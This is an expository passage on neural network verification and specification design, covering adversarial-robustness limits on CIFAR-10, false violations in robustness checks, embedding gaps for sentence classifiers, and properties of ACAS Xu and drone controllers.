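The meaning of a query also depends on the network file, which is written in a separate format, ONNX, that has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what a network format must define and leaving the definitions to each version of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 is writing such definitions for part of ONNX but has not announced a release date.

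## Images and sentences for which the ball is the wrong set

A proof that a network gives one label throughout a ball is useful only if every point in the ball should have that label. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover only inputs the network could receive in operation, but for most tasks nobody can define that set mathematically. People therefore usually use small regions, such as balls, around the training inputs instead. Researchers have tested how well this substitute works for small photographs and short questions.

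### A ceiling near 90%

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Its track with the most entries is CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why the best robust accuracy on that track was only 71% when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%.

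One possible reason was a lack of training images, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. They produced up to 100 million more with image generators of varying quality, and used adversarial training on networks with 6 to 316 million weights. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/Wᵃ + B/nᵇ + E.

Here W is the number of weights, n is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data set grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so the formula can also be used to predict the loss for generated images that match real ones perfectly.

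Even for perfect images, E is about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

The formula also showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network for its data. With good generated images, W and n should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the computation should allow each to be about ten times larger. Guided by this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million samples, with one real photograph for every seven generated images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

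Progress since then has been slow. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97%, with 95.76% on clean images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They also needed generated images. In one comparison, a smaller transformer withstood a PGD attack on 56.9% of the test images after training only on real photographs, and on 73.8% when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

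*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest score on RobustBench is 75.28%, so the best network still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack. That network has the same design as the one from 2024, plus a post-training modification from *MeanSparse* (2024). It labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

### What people saw in the altered images

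AutoAttack fooled the 2024 network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people also labelled the originals. On average, they labelled 64% of the altered images correctly, roughly 25% less than for the originals.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The others no longer showed any object clearly.

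An attack that changes each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255 can coordinate the changes to move the image a Euclidean distance of up to (8/255)·√3,072, or about 1.74. That is twelve times the radius at which Prach and Lampert certified networks on the same photographs.

If people could correctly label every altered image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling from the formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible. Both numbers are rough, though. The three people had also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The altered images were tailored to one network, and an attack on a better network would produce different ones.

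Perfect robust accuracy is mathematically possible on these images too. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of at least 0.21 between training images of different classes, and balls of radius 8/255 touch only when their centers are within about 0.063 of each other. A classifier could therefore give every altered training image the label of its original. To get this perfect score, it would have to label some images as horses when people see another animal, and a network that labeled those images as people do would score lower.

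Most of the failures are still real mistakes by the network. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises its score only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### When a proof of robustness proves an error

Invalid images make a network look worse than it is, but the same flaw in the specification can make a bad network look good, as a one-dimensional example shows.

Suppose the right answer is yes for every number from 0.5 upwards and no below it. Take x̂ = 0.47 and ε = 0.05, so the ball runs from 0.42 to 0.52. If a network answers no at 0.47 and a verifier proves that its answer never changes in the ball, the network is provably wrong between 0.5 and 0.52, a fifth of the ball. A second network that switches to yes at exactly 0.5 is right throughout the ball, but the verifier would report a counterexample, and robust training would push it towards the first network's error. The first network is correct in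 the constant-in-the-ball sense, and the second in the exact-in-the-ball sense.

### Separating true violations from false ones

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how often a verifier reports counterexamples that an expert would not count as mistakes. In one example, α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network classified it as a 6, but the altered digit does look like a 6.

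They let an expert assign each image a set of acceptable labels. A counterexample is a false violation if the network's label for the altered image is in that image's set, and a true violation otherwise. Since no expert could inspect thousands of images, they used a group of other classifiers. A label was acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for digits, or at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10. They took their values of ε from the verification competition.

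For one network on each data set, they also checked the group's verdicts by hand. The table uses their counts for ε = 0.03.

| Images | Counterexamples | False, according to the classifiers | False, after the check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 695 | 48 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 615 | 12 | 35 |

The classifiers were a poor substitute for a person, recognising only 35 of the 79 false violations among the digits and 8 of the 35 among the photographs. They also wrongly labelled 13 real mistakes on digits as false violations. One possible cause is that changes tailored to one network often make others misclassify the input too, as Szegedy and colleagues had found.

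Afzal and colleagues then changed the specification to allow any label that the classifiers accepted for the original image, so α,β-CROWN searched only for other labels. On the digit network, this raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307, out of 993 images. The share of false violations fell to 3.2%. But the new specification is sometimes too lenient. If the original image could be a 1 or a 7, the network can label a clear 1 in the ball as a 7 and still pass.

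By the counts in the table, about 89% of the counterexamples for digits and 94% for photographs were real mistakes, so the flaw in the specification explains few of these networks' failures. For the much more robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues, 28% of the successful attacks produced invalid images. The two studies judged images differently, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a fragile network changes its answer after alterations that mean nothing to a person, whereas an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture shows. If so, a fixed ball becomes a less suitable specification as networks improve.

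### From sentences to vectors

A sentence can't be changed by 0.03, so an embedding has to turn it into a vector, which is a list of numbers, before anyone can draw a ball around it. The embedding is usually a network trained to give nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and a second network classifies the vectors. Almost none of the vectors in a ball come from a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this problem the embedding gap. They also use the term when an embedding puts sentences with different meanings close together.

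The gap also appears outside language. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "no" or "yes", coded as 0 or 1. Checking the two values separately takes a lot of computation when a network has many such inputs, so people usually run the verifier on the whole range from 0 to 1. It may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither "no" nor "yes".

A proof can be equally meaningless for sentences. Casadio and colleagues wanted to verify small classifiers that could act as filters in front of a chatbot. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so that the chatbot always discloses that it is one. The other recognises medical questions, so that the chatbot does not give medical advice. Each takes a sentence as a vector of 30 numbers, so the maximum-norm balls around the example sentences are 30-dimensional cubes.

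To find out whether these cubes contained other sentences, they generated variants of the examples with typing errors, repeated words and similar changes. The medical variants also included rephrasings. They then counted how many variants fell inside any cube and used the verifier ERAN to check the cubes. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Questions | ε | Cubes proved robust | Variants inside a cube |
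|---|---|---|---|
| about robots | 0.005 | 88.7 | 1.95 |
| about robots | 0.05 | 0 | 38.5 |
| medical | 0.005 | 97.9 | 0.09 |
| medical | 0.05 | 5.0 | 28.5 |

With the smaller radius, ERAN proved almost every medical cube robust, but the cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants. In 30 dimensions, dividing a cube's radius by 10 divides its volume by 10^30. Casadio and colleagues chose 0.005 because it was small enough for most proofs to succeed, so the radius depends on the strength of the verifier and the network rather than on what the sentences mean.

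### Regions built from variants of a sentence

Their alternative is to take a sentence, generate a few variants, turn them all into vectors and draw the smallest box that contains them. Unlike a cube, the box can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Before drawing the boxes, they rotate the coordinate axes to fit the data, which makes the boxes tighter. For adversarial training, they run PGD inside these boxes instead of cubes.

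In the next table, the boxes for robot questions come from changes to words, and the medical boxes come from rephrasings by a language model. The cubes have ε = 0.05. The last three columns give the percentage of regions that Marabou proved robust after different kinds of training.

| Regions | Variants inside | Ordinary | Adversarial, on cubes | Adversarial, on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot questions, cubes | 38.5 | 1.8 | 18.5 | 12.2 |
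| robot questions, boxes | 47.7 | 11.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| medical questions, cubes | 28.5 | 38.0 | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| medical questions, boxes | 28.7 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 82.2 |

The boxes for robot questions have about the same average volume as the cubes, yet they contain more variants and are easier to prove robust, so their shape matters. Casadio and colleagues also conclude that knowledge of the variants is the key to successful training. The medical results support this, since training on the boxes gave 16 points more than training on the cubes. For robot questions the difference was only three points, which suggests most of the gain came from adversarial training at roughly the right scale.

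Simply adding the variants to the training data left the proved share of robot boxes at 11.3% and lowered the proved share of medical boxes to 38.2%.

Some of the remaining failures come from the verifier. On the network that gave the 82.2% result, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the boxes. The verification competition added problems of this kind in 2024, and Ladner and colleagues still list them for 2026.

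Real users' sentences would probably fall inside the boxes less often than the test variants did, because those variants came from the same example sentences and much the same programs as the boxes. A question phrased in an entirely new way may well produce a vector outside all the boxes.

### Variants that change the meaning

A box is a sound specification only if the variants keep the meaning of the original, and programs that rewrite sentences may not preserve it. In a second round of experiments, Casadio and colleagues used the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase each sentence up to five times, which turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Two people then checked 290 variants of all kinds. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% did not, though they often disagreed about which ones.

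These errors end up in the boxes. If one rephrasing in five changes the label, a box built around four independent rephrasings has a 59% chance of containing at least one wrongly labelled sentence. When it does, a proof that the classifier gives a single answer throughout the box also proves that it gets that sentence wrong, as in the example with 0.47.

To reduce the problem, they removed variants whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original's. They also introduced a measure called embedding error, the share of regions that a verifier proves robust even though they contain a sentence from the other class. In the worst case, they found 3 such regions out of 3,400, or 0.4% of the approximately 744 that Marabou had proved robust. They found none for medical questions.

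This is encouraging, but the measure counts only variants of sentences that the data set already assigns to the other class, so it misses a robot question that stopped being one when Vicuna rephrased it. The best classifiers in this round had proofs for regions containing 21.7% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones.

### Learning the region from harmless changes

The widths of these boxes come from examples, so no one sets ε. This is a simple way to learn a perturbation map from data, and we can calculate how many examples it needs.

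Suppose that the variants of a sentence come independently from one source and that the axes are fixed in advance. A new variant falls outside the box around n earlier ones only if it has the largest or the smallest value of all n + 1 along some axis. For each axis, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). With k axes, the probability of falling outside is therefore at most

2k/(n + 1).

For k = 30, 1,199 variants of a sentence are enough to reduce this to 5%. The boxes for robot questions used six variants each, too few for the formula to give any guarantee.

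So a finite sample can show which changes are typical, but the bound covers only new variants from the same source, and an attacker would look for unusual ones. The sample also contains only harmless changes, so it cannot reveal harmful points that the box includes by accident. For example, if we shift a handwritten 1 slightly left and slightly right, both copies are still a 1. The smallest box around them lets each pixel vary between its values in the two copies, so it also contains an image with two strokes and, if the two 1s do not overlap, a blank image.

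A generative network could give the region a better shape. It would learn from pairs of original images and harmless variants to turn an image and a short code into a changed version of the image. The ball would then surround a code instead of an image. If the code represented a shift, every point in the ball would produce a shifted digit, and the radius could be just large enough to reproduce most of a separate set of pairs. But the proof would cover only changes that the generative network can produce, and the verifier would have to analyse that network together with the classifier.

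With either method, a person still has to decide which changes are harmless, and that depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues allowed negation in questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, because someone who asks if it is not a machine still wants to know whether it is one. They excluded negation from medical questions, where it would turn a complaint about pain into a report of no pain.

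Someone must also check whether the learned region contains points that should have another label. A person can label any point in the region if the inputs are photographs, much as in the local queries that Gourdeau and colleagues studied. This is usually impossible for sentence vectors, because most points in the region don't correspond to any sentence a person could read.

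## Aircraft and drone controllers: properties not tied to data points

Local robustness constrains a network only near chosen inputs, and for images these neighbourhoods fill almost none of the input space. Take the 60,000 MNIST training digits, each a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. A maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1 has sides of 0.2, so its volume is 0.2^784. All the balls together fill at most

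60,000 × 0.2^784 ≈ 10^−543

of the space of possible images. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object to local specifications for this reason, since a network in use will very likely receive inputs far from any known one.

The balls also do badly when measured by the share of meaningful images they contain. This is a fairer measure than their share of the whole space, because nearly all of that space is visual static, and nobody needs a digit classifier to do anything in particular with static. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest two images were well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. One test image of a 1 lies 0.53 from the nearest training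 image, yet that training image has a counterexample only 0.2 away. According to the paper, the balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images. One reason is that making a pen stroke one pixel wider can turn a pixel from black to white, which is a distance of 1.

Nobody has defined the set of meaningful images, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. A definition would have to separate digits from scribbles, and if it also specified which digit each image shows, it could replace the network.

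### Collision avoidance with five measurements

The problem is much smaller when the inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then replaced it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

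Engineers can name a whole region of such inputs and say what should happen there. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise clear of conflict. Katz and colleagues give the region as intervals:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees to either side of straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly the opposite heading
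- own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
- intruder speed ≥ 960 feet per second

For every input in this region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. At these speeds, the aircraft cover the distance between them in less than a second.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tested, in about eight hours of computation. They left out three networks that handle encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute.

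The researchers checked ten properties, and two of the failures had quite different causes. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the property itself was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the behaviour was acceptable. Property 8 says that after a "weak left" advisory, if the vertical separation is large, the network should advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". The counterexample was a real fault, since the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

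These checks are now routine. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Three tools solved every instance within the 116-second limit, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. Property 2 probably accounts for about three quarters of the counterexamples, since 35 networks were already known to violate it.

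### What a labelled encounter leaves out

A labelled example for ACAS Xu is one encounter with its scores from the table. Property 3 covers infinitely many encounters, and it rules out one advisory but allows any of the other four. Even if all the examples from inside the region satisfy the property, a network can fit them and still violate the property between them, as with network B's pulse.

The region of property 3 may not contain any examples. With the widest input ranges that Katz and colleagues use, it is about one 40-millionth of the input space. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers rules from the activity of a network's nodes, uses a training set of 288,165 inputs for one ACAS Xu network. If these were spread evenly, there would be a 0.7% chance of at least one falling inside the region, though real data may well be denser at close range.

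All 42 networks satisfy property 3, although their designers trained them only to reproduce the table. Having only five inputs must help. Under the nearest-neighbour bound of Prach and Lampert, with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, 3.7 million examples are enough for k = 5, compared with 37·10^784 for MNIST. So even if a property concerns inputs outside the data set, which is the reason Cordeiro and colleagues gave for robustness, ordinary training can produce networks that satisfy it.

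The table's entries can also serve as the specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used them this way for two simplified open-source collision-avoidance systems. They compared each network with the table at every grid point and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table, which the system consults before it runs the network. The best networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and with the smaller table the system matches all of them.

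This guarantee covers only the grid points, but real encounters fall between them. An earlier version of the method, also described by Christensen and colleagues, divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advisories throughout each box were consistent with the table. The system stored every box that failed the check. This approach covers encounters between grid points, but the table has no entries for those encounters, so someone first has to decide which advisories count as consistent there.

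### A drone that should follow a line

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated drone, a few centimetres across, that glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass and is meant to descend along a straight line. They recorded 24 commands from a conventional controller in each of nine simulated flights, then trained a network with 11 hidden nodes to imitate those commands.

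Ideally, they wanted to prove that from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a distance y* of the line and stays there. None of the tools they used could check this, because Marabou does not handle the differential equations of flight and CORA, a tool that computes which states a system can reach, does not handle unlimited time. So they wrote four properties of the network alone, for all inputs within the range of the training data:

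1. If the drone is at least y* above the line, the network makes it pitch down.
2. If it is at least y* below the line, the network makes it pitch up.
3. If it is within y* of the line and at an intermediate angle, the command is intermediate too.
4. If it is above the line by at most y*, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the network makes it pitch up.

In properties 1 and 2, a smaller y* is a stronger guarantee. The table gives the critical y* for each network.

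| Property | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Trained with DL2 | Trained with Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | failed | failed | – | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial training penalised the steepest change in output that PGD found around each training point. The networks in the last two columns came from Flinkow and colleagues' framework, with y* = 2.

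Training for property 1 improved the guarantee but left it far from 2. Adversarial training, which does not use the line, did about as well, though the comparison is loose because the networks also differed in structure. Horizontal positions in the study range only from 0.48 to 41.7, and Kessler and colleagues themselves call regions this wide useless in practice.

I would not take the property 4 result as evidence that the network learned something absent from its training data. It would otherwise be the most interesting result for the claim about learning, because the data do not contain the required behaviour and even the ordinary network passed, reportedly for every y*. But the result is hard to reconcile with property 1. The adversarially trained network commands "pitch down" at every height of 30 or more above the line, whereas property 4 with y* = 40 requires "pitch up" for some states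 at those heights. Both can hold only if the command in those states is exactly neutral or the permitted inputs exclude those states. With y* = 0, property 4 covers only states exactly on the line.

Property 5 was local robustness around the training points. Kessler and colleagues set the allowed output change to L*/ε, where L* is a chosen threshold, so the bound is tighter for a larger ball. The table shows how often the property held with ε = 0.001.

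| L* | Allowed change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 0.01, Marabou timed out on the ordinary network at every threshold except the loosest, but it produced results for the adversarially trained network at all thresholds.

Some failures may not be failures of robustness. With ε = 0.0001 and an allowed change of 0.1, the ordinary network failed at 3.9% of the training points. If these were robustness failures, the network's output would have to change about a thousand times as fast as its input. The published code compares the network's output in the ball with the command recorded in the training data, not with the network's output at the centre. If the experiments used that code, a poor fit to the data would also count as a failure.

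The clearest improvement appeared when the analysis included the drone's motion. Kessler and colleagues fixed five of the six starting values and let the height vary from 1.43 to 4.29. Using CORA, they showed that the adversarially trained network always brings the drone within 2 of the line after 20 seconds, but the ordinary network failed this test. They caution that the adversarially trained network may simply have imitated the original controller better.

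### Points, regions and pairs

The properties so far concern either a ball around a data point or a region an engineer described. Other properties compare the network's outputs for any two inputs.

| Kind of property | Example | What the examples contribute | What a person must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| around data points | local robustness | the centres of the balls, and sometimes the labels | the radius, the distance and the allowed change |
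| over a region | property 3 of ACAS Xu | a check on whether the property is reasonable | the region and the acceptable outputs |
| between any two inputs | global robustness, monotonicity, fairness | rarely more than a few comparable pairs | which pairs to compare and how their outputs must relate |

Examples can show that a property specified over a region is too strict. Kessler and colleagues chose y* = 2 partly because the training data contained no counterexamples at that threshold. If they had chosen a stricter threshold that the original controller violated, imitating the data would have conflicted with satisfying the property.

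Monotonicity means that raising one input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output (or never raises it). Ladner and colleagues list it as a requirement for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, so Boetius and Leue run two copies of the network side by side. One small auxiliary network generates the pairs and another checks the outputs, so an existing verifier can check the whole construction as a single network.

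Their formal definition of monotonicity also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. It compares two cases in which one input is at least as large in the second as in the first, but it doesn't hold the other inputs fixed. If that one input is equal in both cases, they can be compared in either order, so their outputs must be equal. The output can therefore depend only on that input, which is a far stricter requirement than monotonicity.

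Boetius and Leue formalise a version of fairness that requires the same decision for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex. A data set of job applicants will rarely contain two such people. If past decisions were biased, a network that fits them well may learn the bias, so more data of the same kind could make the property harder to satisfy. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that the definition is also weak because a network that is not given the attribute satisfies it trivially, even if other inputs reveal the attribute.

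The three kinds can overlap. One competition network predicts how long an aircraft component will last. Its designers at Collins Aerospace specified robustness and monotonicity around individual test points, and "if-then" properties over whole ranges of inputs.

Some properties cover the entire input space. In the cersyve benchmark, tools check whether a certificate for a control system is valid at every state within given bounds, including whether the system stays in the certified set once inside. The tasks have between two and six state variables. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

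### Specifications read from the network

Geng and colleagues wanted specifications that cover more images than balls do, without anyone having to describe a digit. For each digit, they ran its training images through the network and recorded which ReLUs were on for at least 99% of them and which were off for at least 99%. This list is the digit's activation pattern. The specification requires the network to label every input that follows the pattern as that digit.

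For the digit 1, Marabou proved this for all possible images, with no restriction to a ball. Among the test images, 959 of the 1,135 showing a 1 (84%) follow the pattern, and none showing another digit do. Across all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow the pattern for their own label and 24 images follow the pattern for a different one. Marabou also helped prove that no image can follow two of these patterns at once.

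The number of images a pattern covers depends heavily on the 99% threshold. If a node has to behave the same way for all training images of a digit, fewer nodes qualify and the pattern is easier to satisfy. The pattern for the digit 1 then covers 1,124 of the 1s, but also eight images of other digits, and some inputs satisfy two patterns at once. At 90%, more nodes qualify and the pattern covers only 126 of the 1s.

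However, a specification taken from a network cannot correct that network. For example, in network B, all five ReLUs are off at the training input 0, and this pattern holds for exactly the inputs up to 0. At the training input 1, all are on except ReLU(x − 1), and this pattern holds for the inputs above 0.08 and up to 1. B behaves just like network A on both sets, so a verifier would find nothing wrong. It would miss the pulse, which lies between 0.02 and 0.08, where neither pattern applies.

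Similarly, in their experiments, Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples within a radius of 0.05 and used Marabou to check only the points in each ball that also followed the 99% pattern. All seven then passed. The networks had not changed and the counterexamples were still in the balls, but the new specification excluded them.

The patterns could still serve as a filter that accepts a label only when the image follows the verified pattern and passes other images to a person. The filter would also accept any mistake that the network makes consistently. Geng and colleagues show one test image that follows a pattern for 1 although its label is 7. They attribute the mismatch to the data, since the image also looks like a 1 to people, but neither the pattern nor the proof could have shown whether the data was at fault.
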